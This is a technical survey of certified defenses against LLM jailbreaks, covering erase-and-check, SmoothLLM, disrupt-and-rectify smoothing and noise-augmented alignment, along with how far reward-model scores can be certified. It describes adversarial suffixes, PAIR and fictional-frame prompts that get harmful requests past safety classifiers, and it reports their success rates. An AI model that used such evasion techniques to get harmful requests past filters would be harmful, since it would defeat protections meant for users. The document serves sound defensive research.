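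The varying rate makes the proof harder because inserting or deleting a word also changes the rate. Two texts of different lengths can then produce the same copy with different probabilities, even when the copy contains none of the changed words. Huang and colleagues bound this effect by solving another packing problem. Their algorithm increases the radius one edit at a time, checking every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, until the guarantee fails.

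On four datasets (Yelp reviews, IMDB, SpamAssassin and LUN), the adaptive methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, with accuracy at most two points lower than with a fixed rate. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

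### The cost in model calls

The number of copies needed depends mostly on how close the clean score must be to 1. CERT-ED and AdaptDel use 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 4,000 to estimate the radius, so certifying a text takes 5,000 calls to the classifier. The malware certificates needed thousands of calls, compared with more than 10^308 to check every possible edit to 128 bytes.

Deletion also reduces the computation per call because it shortens the text. At a deletion rate of 90%, a thousand copies contain about as many tokens as a hundred full texts. In the CERT-ED experiments, deletion was about three times as fast as masking, which leaves every copy at its original length.

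Certificates with a very low threshold take far more computation. With a million copies for each of 50 requests, Chen and colleagues had to run the purifier and the detector 50 million times for each configuration. All the experiments together took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Their recalculation shows that 100,000 copies would have given the same average radius for the three detectors, so they could have avoided most of this computation. With 10,000 copies, the average for masking would have fallen from 1.64 to 1.39.

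A developer can certify a set of test requests once, before release, but the live system also has to estimate a smoothed score for every request it receives. The certificate guarantees only that the true smoothed score of an edited request is at least τ, which may mean that just one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. A system that checks 1,000 copies of such a request would find no harmful-looking copy about 95% of the time and let the request through. It would have to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of catching the request.

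## Guarantees that assume the attack has a particular form

A guarantee that covers only one kind of attack can be much stronger than one that covers every edit, and it can need far fewer calls to the classifier. Many automated attacks add a suffix to a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, and a search program chooses it to make a safety classifier pass the request or an assistant answer it. The request itself stays intact, so a defense can recover it by deleting tokens from the end.

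### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, turned this idea into a procedure called erase-and-check. It uses an ordinary safety classifier, which they call the filter, and a budget of d tokens:

1. Run the filter on the whole text.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the text if the filter flagged any of these d + 1 versions.

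To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then P itself, so the filter flags it and the procedure flags the whole text.

Over any set of harmful requests, the detection rate under such attacks is therefore at least the filter's rate on the bare requests, which can be measured without running any attacks. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. Its training data included the other 400 AdvBench requests, so its rate on harmful requests from elsewhere may be lower.

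Erase-and-check prevents any suffix within the budget from getting a test request past DistilBERT. Without it, 12 appended tokens were enough to get every test request through.

The guarantee is this strong because one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt, even if all the others pass. Kumar and colleagues also proved that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Chen and colleagues' very low threshold relies on a similar asymmetry.

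### More positions, more checks

If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, the procedure must also try deleting tokens there. The table gives the number of checks for a 40-token text and a budget of 20 tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Growth with text length n and budget d | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n · d | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | about 620 billion |

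The certified accuracy is the same in all three cases because one of the versions checked is always the original request, but the running time differs. With DistilBERT, checking a short harmless request took 0.3 seconds for an attack of one block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for an attack of six scattered tokens.

Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless text, 21 checks would produce a false alarm 2% of the time, and 611 checks 46% of the time. Real errors are less independent because the versions resemble each other. In the suffix case, Kumar and colleagues found that the procedure passed at least 97% of harmless requests with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. They had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless requests and told Llama 2 to treat incomplete ones as harmless.

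These requests were an easy test. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as solar energy, and they averaged about 14 tokens, so a budget of 20 or 30 tokens usually covers the whole text and adds few checks. A harder case is "How do I kill my neighbour in this video game?", which sounds violent once the last four words are removed. Even a perfect filter should flag that shortened version, so the rule itself causes the false alarm on the full question.

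Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found a much larger drop in performance on a benchmark of harmless instructions. Adding erase-and-check lowered the share of prompts that GPT-3.5 handled correctly from 63.2% to 47.2%, and Vicuna's share from 38.1% to 19.3%. If their version left the prompts it passed unchanged, as the original procedure does, it must have blocked about a quarter of the prompts that GPT-3.5 would have handled correctly and about half of those that Vicuna would have.

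### Detection without smoothness

Erase-and-check guarantees that harmful requests stay detected, which is a weaker property than a smooth score. Let f be the filter's score and g the highest score among the shortened versions. For a request P and a suffix s within the budget, the theorem says that

g(P + s) ≥ f(P)

The theorem limits only how low the score g can fall when someone adds tokens. Adding a single token may raise g from 0 to 1, and substituting one word of the request may lower it from 1 to 0. The theorem also doesn't limit false positives, since a filter that flags every text satisfies it.

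The inequality also has g on one side and f on the other, so it doesn't cover everything that erase-and-check flags. Suppose the filter misses a harmful request but flags the version left after exactly d deletions, so erase-and-check flags the request. If an attacker appends one token, reaching that version takes d + 1 deletions, and the request may get through.

Kumar and colleagues see little need to protect harmless requests from attack, because users have no reason to get their own requests refused. Someone else might have a reason to get them refused, such as whoever wrote a web page that an assistant reads.

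### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. It has no guarantee, but it caught more than 90% of requests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. For a 20-token suffix and a budget of 20, the sample includes the request without any of its suffix only 30% of the time, so deleting part of the suffix must often have been enough to defeat the attack.

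*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defense on this fragility. The system makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and has the assistant answer every copy. A judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict. In effect, the judge's verdict is a yes-or-no score for the prompt, and the vote smooths that score. With a majority vote and only 10% of characters changed, the assumption-free masking certificate gives no guarantee against even one edit, so Robey and colleagues add an assumption about the attack.

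They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let p be the probability that random noise changes at least k of them. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability p, and the whole defense succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For example, suppose a 168-character prompt ends in a 95-character suffix, the noise changes 16 characters, and k is 8. Then p is about 0.78, and ten copies raise the probability of success to about 99%. If k is 17, the noise can never change enough characters, and the guaranteed probability is zero.

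Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly false, because it requires every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail. Any other working suffix that differs by that much would violate it, and Kumar and colleagues say automated search can produce an endless supply of working suffixes. Robey and colleagues call their assumption a simplifying one and support it with experiments in which changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

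With more than six copies and enough noise, the defense reduced the success rate of these suffixes from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. The noise also harmed ordinary performance. Changing 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

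### Replacing the assumption with a fitted curve

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks survive as more characters change. The success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at a particular number of changes. They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once random noise has changed at least k of its characters. If ε is 0, every such change must defeat the attack.

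Their method chooses k from a curve fitted to the measurements. For optimized suffixes on Llama 2, with randomly scattered character changes, the success rate after i changes was approximately

0.292 · e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013

If a developer accepts an ε of 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the noise changes 24. The probability that at least six changes fall in the suffix is 0.98, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 · 0.98, or about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies for a 95% chance of a successful defense, but the formula gives more than 99.99% with ten. Two copies would be enough for 95%, because a tie counts as a successful defense.

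These high figures assume that the average rate over many suffixes applies to each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the rest always fail after six changes. The average success rate is then 5%, as required, but the defense would stop only about 95% of attacks, however many copies it used. The curve's constant term, 0.013, may come from a few such suffixes or from errors by the judge.

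The result is a statistical forecast for attacks that resemble the measured ones. It isn't a certificate in the usual sense because it doesn't identify a set of inputs on which the defense must succeed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say developers need to refit the curve for each model and attack, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, so the same target requires more noise or more copies. An attacker could also select suffixes that survive noise, and the old curve would then underestimate the attack's success rate.

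### Noise-augmented alignment

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to smoothing over tokens. Their system shows the model all of the application's own instructions and formatting but only a random, fixed-size subset of the user's tokens, and takes a majority vote over many such subsets. Before deployment, they train the model to recognize harmful requests from partial text, which they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

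The guarantee is meant to cover every text made by substituting at most R of the user's tokens. It assumes that the attacker can't alter the application's instructions, but it doesn't assume that a suffix is fragile. The researchers also mention insertions and deletions, but the proof doesn't cover them because it compares texts position by position.

With 70% of the user's tokens visible, they report that the success rate of optimized suffixes on Llama 3 8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report a certified accuracy of 89.4% and an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. The certified figures can't be right, because the theorem doesn't follow from its proof. Let ρ be the probability that a random subset contains none of the edited tokens, and let the margin be the winning label's share of the votes minus the other label's share. The proof shows that the decision is safe if the margin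 exceeds

2 · (1 − ρ)

but the theorem requires only a margin above 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1.

The lower requirement fails for a classifier that flags the 70% of copies in which one particular word is visible, plus a few others. This classifier meets the theorem's condition for one edit, but replacing that word makes it pass nearly every copy.

Under the proof's condition, certifying one edit at 70% visibility requires a margin above 1.4. No margin can exceed 1, so the method certifies no edits at this setting. To certify one, it would have to hide more than half of the user's tokens. At 10% visibility, it could certify at most six substitutions, but Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. Even under their own condition, an average radius of 14.6 is impossible with the 100,000 copies they used, because sampling error would limit the radius to seven.

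The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, so the training may still be useful. Its effect on ordinary performance is unclear because two tables give different accuracies at the same setting, 94.1% and 67.9%, and the text describes both as results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the harm that SmoothLLM's noise does to ordinary prompts. Their method randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it, translating it or otherwise rewriting it. The assistant answers the repaired copies, and the system takes a majority vote over the answers. In the better of two versions, a small trained network chooses the type of repair.

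The guarantee says that the vote refuses a prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy is refused with probability at least

1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation gives a requirement of only about 0.70.

This guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, and only if the assistant already refuses most repaired copies of it. It implies nothing about a prompt that differs by even one word. To relate the guarantee to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal probability rises by at least L for each unit of noise. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term normally means a maximum rate of change and their L is a minimum. They also don't prove that any model satisfies this assumption.

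The table shows the results for Vicuna. The attack columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last column gives accuracy on harmless instructions. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several strategies for persuading a model to comply.

| Defense | Optimized suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
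| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The repair step preserved almost all of Vicuna's ordinary performance, which is the method's main advantage. Erase-and-check stopped more of the PAIR attacks, although its theorem doesn't cover rewritten requests. Erase-and-check's high rate of false alarms may explain part of this result, since a procedure that blocks many harmless prompts will also block many attacks its guarantee doesn't cover.

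### An audit with fluent prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested whether such assumptions hold for harmful prompts written in ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources. Each prompt places a harmful request inside a fictional or hypothetical frame, so the harmful intent runs through the whole text and there is no suffix to remove. They applied erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and four other defenses to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense should do if its assumption failed.

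As predicted, letting erase-and-check delete more text made no difference. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the procedure could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, compared with 13.33% without a defense. At 50%, it deleted 198 tokens on average. For every prompt, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe, so no deletion exposed a harmful request that the full text had concealed.

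This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that detection stays at the filter's rate on the text without its suffix. When a fluent prompt has no suffix, that text is the whole prompt, so the theorem doesn't guarantee detection if the filter fails to recognize the prompt as harmful.

Changing a few characters doesn't alter what a story is about, so k, the number of changed characters needed to make the attack fail, would have to be larger than the number that the noise changes, and the formula then guarantees nothing. With SmoothLLM, attacks succeeded 15.17% of the time on average, slightly more often than with no defense. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% to 38%. The researchers suggest that noise disturbs the surface features that the model uses to recognize requests it should refuse. The increase on Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the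 largest of 30 comparisons, so some of it could be due to chance. If it is real, it contradicts the assumption by Lin and colleagues that more noise always produces more refusals.

The averages depend mostly on two models. Without a defense, four of the six refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56. The prompts were already public, so developers may have trained the other four to refuse them.

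Some of the erase-and-check results also suggest that the audit's version differed from the original. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%, although a procedure that can only block prompts shouldn't help an attacker. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful attacks as misses even though every shortened version was labeled unsafe. The original rule blocks a prompt if any version is flagged, so if the filter produced those labels, the rule would have stopped these attacks and lowered the success rate to about 8%. The audit included no optimized suffixes, so it can't confirm that its versions of the defenses work on the attacks they were designed for.

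The attackers in the audit didn't adapt their prompts to the defenses, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than the audit's success rates suggest. This doesn't affect the finding that ordinary fluent prompts fall outside the assumptions. Evidence on how much adaptation helps is limited. Robey and colleagues optimized suffixes against an approximation of SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than ordinary ones. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against each defended version of Vicuna, its success rate rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM, from 6% to 12% against erase-and-check, and from 20% to 22% against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing.

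## How meaning limits the size of any guarantee

Even a perfect safety classifier would have a small certified radius on a short request, because a few edits can make the request harmless. Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound from this. Suppose a judge who always understands the meaning calls a request harmful. Let K (not the Lipschitz constant) be the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed before the request stops expressing a harmful intent. Changing those K tokens can make the request harmless, and a correct judge must then change the verdict, so the judge's radius is at most K − 1.

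Replacing a critical word with a synonym doesn't count as removal, because the information is still there. In Chen and colleagues' example, a request contains a harmful action and a target, so K is 2 and the radius is at most 1. K is 2 only if either part alone still reveals the intent. If the request is harmful only when both parts are present, removing one makes it harmless, and K is 1.

The true limit can be lower than K − 1, because a substitution can add an innocent meaning as well as remove a harmful one. Chen and colleagues show a purifier, the model that repairs noisy copies, changing a request to "hack into" a corporate network to one to "log into" it. That one-word change made the request harmless, so a correct judge has a radius of 0 at the original request. If "hack" had been blanked out instead, a reader might still have guessed the intent.

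### When the ceiling applies to a classifier

Chen and colleagues estimated K for each of their 50 short AdvBench requests. The ceiling on the certified radius, K − 1, averaged 2.12 tokens, and the best radius in their main comparison was 2.02, for GPT-4o. Counted in characters, the ceiling was 4.04 and the best radius was 3.84. On these requests, the better detectors have small certificates largely because a correct judge could tolerate so few edits. Vicuna's radius of about 1 leaves more room for improvement. The ceiling is uncertain because the researchers annotated each request only once, without independent annotators.

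The K − 1 ceiling applies only if every nearby text the classifier flags is really harmful. A classifier that keeps flagging a request after its harmful meaning is gone can have a larger radius. This happened when GPT-4o was the purifier, and the average radius rose to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the critical words have changed.

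If the annotations are right, an average of 2.76 means that at least one request had a certified radius of K or more. The certified region then contains a harmless text that the classifier provably flags, which is a false alarm. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had the same problem. The very low threshold makes such cases more likely because a few harmful-looking copies are enough to flag a text.

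### The noise ceiling

Smoothing imposes a second ceiling because the noise sometimes hides all the critical words. If masks hide each token with probability β, they hide all K critical tokens in a share β^K of the copies. Chen and colleagues assume that the detector gives these copies a score of 0. Even if it gives every other copy a score of 1, the clean score satisfies

p_A ≤ 1 − β^K

With β = 0.25 and K = 3, the clean score can't exceed 0.984. Substituting the highest possible clean score into the formula for the masking radius gives

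log(β^K + τ) / log β

which is always less than K, so it rounds down to K − 1 or less. When K is small, as it is for short requests, β^K is much larger than τ. The value is then only slightly below K, and the two ceilings are nearly the same. Chen and colleagues' averages are 2.12 and 2.10, a difference equivalent to one token on one of the 50 requests. A purifier that guesses the hidden words breaks this ceiling too, because the detector's score is then no longer 0 when all the critical tokens are hidden.

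Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times and certified Llama-3-8B on the longer texts to separate the ceilings. The table gives average radii in tokens. The noise ceiling is for random replacement at β = 0.25.

| Repetitions | K − 1 ceiling | Noise ceiling | Random replacement, β = 0.25 | Masking, β = 0.25 | Masking, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
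| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 5.90 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 6.84 | 3.88 |

With five repetitions, the certificate for random replacement is within 1.34 tokens of the noise ceiling but about 8 tokens below the K − 1 ceiling. Better detectors could therefore close only a small part of the gap to K − 1 at this noise rate.

Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to noise being more likely to remove necessary information as requests get longer. Their formula suggests the opposite. With five repetitions, K averages 15.6, and noise at β = 0.25 would hide that many critical tokens in fewer than one copy in a billion, so the clean score could be almost exactly 1. β and the threshold together limit the radius under masking to 7 tokens for β = 0.25 and 4 for β = 0.1. The results of 6.84 and 3.88 are close to these limits. The noise ceiling of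 7.96 can exceed 7 because it uses random replacement and ignores sampling error.

More noise would raise the ceiling for such long texts. With β = 0.5 and K = 15, the masking formula gives 13, only one below K − 1. The detector would then have to recognize almost every copy with half its tokens hidden, which is easier when the text contains the same request five times.

### How artificial repetition is

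Repetition makes a text longer without adding meaning. Chen and colleagues multiplied K by the number of repetitions instead of annotating the repeated requests again. They reasoned that a request remains harmful as long as one copy is intact. They note that the experiment isolates the effect of length and doesn't show how certificates behave on natural long texts.

A long natural text may contain its harmful request only once. If a 300-word story contains a hidden request with three critical words, K is still 3 and the ceiling is still 2. Spam and malware are more like the repeated requests, because their evidence is spread throughout.

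Adding a few words can also change a request's meaning without touching its critical tokens. Chen and colleagues append "Do not answer this", which they count as four tokens, to a request for bomb-making instructions. They argue that a reader may reasonably consider the result harmless, and their detector labelled a similar text safe. The same phrase can follow any request, so if their reading is right, no correct judge can have an edit-distance radius above 3 on any harmful request, however long.

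This example also casts doubt on the ceiling of 14.60, because overwriting a few tokens in the last repetition with the same phrase takes far fewer than 15 substitutions. The reading is disputable, since an assistant might ignore the phrase and answer the request. Erase-and-check is designed to be cautious, so it flags the longer text whenever its filter flags the original request.

### Over-smoothing

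As β approaches 1, the copies of different texts become more alike, and the certificate is less informative about the detector's ability to distinguish them. At β = 1, all texts of the same length become the same row of masks and get the same smoothed score, so the radius is either zero or infinite. It was zero in Chen and colleagues' experiment on whole requests, because a fully masked request contains nothing for the detector to flag as harmful.

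The radius in their suffix experiment was likewise infinite because the system always kept the first 10 tokens visible and ignored the rest of the text. The system cannot detect harmful text that starts at the eleventh token.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the same point with a classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, even one that changes the input's meaning. The paper also describes a less extreme case, a classifier that separates points on a small sphere from points on a larger one but ignores 10 of their 500 coordinates. Shifting an outer point's length into the ignored coordinates makes the classifier label it as an inner point. Moving an inner point outwards along those coordinates changes its true label but not the classifier's output. Ignoring the coordinates therefore causes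 both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance.

### Why no radius fits the meaning

Edit distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning, as the two refusals that Pinneri and Louizos scored at 0.98 and 0.41 show. Turning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" into "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" takes at least six word edits (five substitutions and one deletion, ignoring punctuation). Replacing "cannot" with "can" in the first sentence takes only one edit, but it turns a refusal into an offer to answer.

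A certificate with a radius from 1 to 5 therefore covers the reversal but not the paraphrase. A radius of 6 covers both, but also every seven-word sentence that begins with "I". Any such region includes edits that should change the score and misses many that should leave it unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a judge if every text with the same correct label as x is closer to x than every text with a different label. Edit distance lacks this property. When a distance isn't aligned, no radius works for some inputs. A radius too small to reach the nearest text with a different label leaves some texts with the same correct label unprotected, and a larger one forces the classifier to give a wrong answer somewhere inside it.

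They also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a distance, one could take a single example of each label and give any new text the label of the closer example. That label would always be correct by the definition of alignment, so an aligned distance for safety would already provide a perfect safety classifier.

### What the remedies would need

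Noise that depends on the text could mask filler words often and critical words rarely, for example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. If these probabilities are fixed, the masking bound still holds, with β^d replaced by the product of the edited words' masking probabilities. With a clean score of 0.9999 and Chen and colleagues' threshold, the bound certifies up to 12 edits to filler words but only one edit to a critical word. These limits are much closer to what a reader would tolerate than a single radius for all words.

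An edit can change the masking rates, which makes a guarantee harder to prove. Suppose replacing one word raises the masking rate of 100 unchanged words from 0.1 to 0.2. At least 15 of them are then masked in 92% of copies, up from 7%. The average score from a scorer that depends only on the number of masks could change by 0.85, even without any effect from the replaced word itself. A proof must therefore cover the noise the system would use on every neighbouring text.

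Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier certificates for input-dependent noise on images lacked this step and weren't justified. They proved that the noise level can vary only slightly between neighbouring images. For a small image with a clean score of 0.999, no certificate can cover a neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of the original's. For a larger image, the limit is 99.4%.

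For text, Huang and colleagues derive bounds for any rule that sets the deletion rate based on the input, but applying them to an arbitrary rule requires an exhaustive search of the neighbouring texts. Their efficient algorithm works only when the rate depends solely on length. Even the general rule applies one rate to all the tokens in a text, so it can't delete critical tokens less often than others. Cheng and colleagues treat tokens differently, but their method adds noise only to the words that carry the meaning and leaves the formatting unchanged.

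Restricting edits to synonym swaps avoids much of the mismatch. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, smooths a classifier by masking random words and replacing them with words of similar meaning. A proof requires a fixed set of replacements for each word and a known overlap between these sets. If a model chooses replacements based on context, editing one word can change the sets for other words, which brings back the problem of input-dependent noise.

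The proof also assumes that the listed words are interchangeable. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) point out in *Balanced Adversarial Training* that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in "the whole race of human kind". They also tested whether training on synonyms makes models overlook real changes in meaning. They used SAFER's random synonym replacement to train two models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then attacked each model with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and with a single antonym, which should usually change it.

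| Model | Training | Synonyms wrongly change the answer | Antonym wrongly leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| | SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| | Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER training made both models much more stable under synonyms and less responsive to antonyms. The balanced method pulls a sentence's internal representation towards its synonym versions and away from its antonym versions. It improved both results over normal training, but it protected less well against synonyms than SAFER did and provides no certificate. Some antonyms don't change the correct answer, so the last column somewhat overstates the errors.

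A semantic distance would replace the count of edits with a measure of how far two meanings are apart. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes what one can prove about an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector. Someone first lists a finite set of edits that preserve the meaning of x and another set that change it. The certificate then compares two squared distances between embeddings:

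gap = (smallest distance for a listed change of meaning) − (largest distance for a listed paraphrase)

If the listed paraphrases move the embedding by at most 0.05 and the listed changes of meaning move it by at least 0.20, the gap is 0.15, and any cutoff between the two values separates the lists. If we add a negation that moves the embedding by only 0.03 to the second list, the gap becomes −0.02 and no cutoff works. Adding examples never widens the gap, so nobody can inflate the guarantee by adding easy ones.

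The same calculation would work for a reward model or safety classifier, with score changes in place of embedding distances. It would test both kinds of error, but only on the listed texts. Extending the guarantee to unlisted paraphrases would require a bound on how the scorer behaves between the listed texts, and a reliable way to decide which texts count as paraphrases. Smoothing over randomly generated paraphrases would still require a similar bound, because two equivalent texts would have to produce overlapping sets of paraphrases with known probabilities. Proving that for a neural paraphrasing model is much like bounding the original scorer.

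## Whether reward scores can be certified

The certificates for safety classifiers cover a yes-or-no decision, but reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score itself. A scalar head has no maximum or minimum output, so the masking bound, which assumes scores between 0 and 1, doesn't apply to it directly. Penalties such as sum-to-zero regularization discourage extreme scores but don't rule them out.

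Small score differences can also have large effects in training. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers therefore produce the same update whether their rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 2.01 or 2, 2, 2 and 3. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by ten would make its Lipschitz constant ten times smaller without changing these updates. The variant Dr.GRPO leaves out the division, so the size of the differences does affect its updates.

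Most work on randomized smoothing deals with classification, according to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which develops a version for models that output a number. That version adds Gaussian noise to numerical inputs, so it doesn't cover token edits. Four searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no published certified bound on how far token edits can move the score of a reward model or a language-model judge. The bounds below for clipped rewards, medians and rankings are derived from published smoothing results but aren't published results themselves.

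### Smoothing a clipped reward

Clipping replaces every reward below a lower limit a with a, and every reward above an upper limit b with b. Chen and colleagues note that any bounded function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so their masking bound carries over. If g(x) is the average clipped reward over randomly masked copies of x, then d substitutions can change it by at most

|g(x') − g(x)| ≤ (b − a) · (1 − β^d)

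Random deletion gives the same formula for insertions and deletions as well.

Keeping the effect within a tenth of the range therefore requires β = 0.9 for one substitution and about 0.98 for five. At β = 0.98, roughly six tokens of a 300-token answer remain visible.

The Llama-based Skywork reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 and random tokens −3.4, so a plausible range for it would be −5 to 20. With β = 0.9, one substitution could move the smoothed reward by at most 2.5 points. That limit is too small for an edit that should lower the reward by 4 points, such as adding "not" to a medical answer. Clipping to that range would also lower the optimized gibberish's score from 43.8 to 20, which is still above GPT-5's average.

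### Using the median

Averages give weak bounds when outputs vary widely, because the bound has to allow for the most extreme values. For models that locate objects in images, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the average over noisy copies of the input with the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Their guarantee depends on how tightly the outputs for the noisy copies cluster, and it holds even if the output has no upper or lower limit.

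The same idea works for masked text. The masked copies of x and x' differ with probability at most 1 − β^d, so the share of copies that score below any given value can change by no more than that. After d substitutions, the median therefore stays between two percentiles of the original scores, at

50% − (1 − β^d) and 50% + (1 − β^d)

The table compares the two methods at β = 0.9. The calculation for the average uses a range of 25 points, and the one for the median is based on the assumption that the scores of the masked copies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points.

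| Substitutions | Largest change in clipped average | Percentiles that contain the new median | Largest change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 40th to 60th | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 23rd to 77th | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 9th to 91st | 2.7 |
| 7 | 13.0 | none | no guarantee |

The median gives much stronger guarantees in this example, but only because the assumed scores are close together. A reward model whose score depends heavily on which words are visible would have widely spread percentiles. The median's bound also has to be estimated separately for each text, whereas the bound on the clipped average is the same for all texts.

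### Certifying a ranking

Suppose answer 1 has a higher smoothed reward than answer 2, and someone substitutes d₁ tokens in the first and d₂ in the second. In the worst case, the first reward falls and the second rises. The ranking is certain to survive if

g(answer 1) − g(answer 2) > (b − a) · (2 − β^d₁ − β^d₂)

With β = 0.9 and one substitution in each answer, the gap must exceed a fifth of the range, or 5 points in the Skywork example. One substitution in a shared prompt requires the same gap, because it can change both rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 5-point gap without masking corresponds to a preference probability of over 99%. Masking most of the text will probably also shrink the gaps, so few pairs would qualify.

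Comparing masked copies directly avoids the need for clipping. The system masks both answers at random many times and records the share of trials, p, in which the first answer scores higher. The majority preference is safe if

p − (1 − β^(d₁ + d₂)) > 1/2

With β = 0.9 and one substitution in each answer, p must exceed 0.69. This would suit software that picks the better of two answers, but it doesn't give the size of the difference, which training may need.

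The closest published certificate for a text scorer comes from web search. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, consider a model that scores documents for relevance to a query from 0 to 1. Their method, CertDR, averages each document's score over random synonym replacements, as SAFER does for classifiers. It certifies a result list if no document below the top K can enter the top K, even if someone replaces every word in it with a listed synonym. The condition is

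score of document K − score of document K + 1 > largest possible gain from synonyms

Only lower-ranked documents can change, so the right-hand side contains one score change instead of two.

Even with this advantage, CertDR certified few lists. With BERT as the scorer and K = 1, it certified 15.5% of 200 queries on full documents and 14.0% on short passages. With K = 10, the figures were 3.0% and 9.5%. Smoothing also made the rankings worse. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a relevant document always ranks first, fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on full documents, and to 0.23 when the scorer had no training on noisy text.

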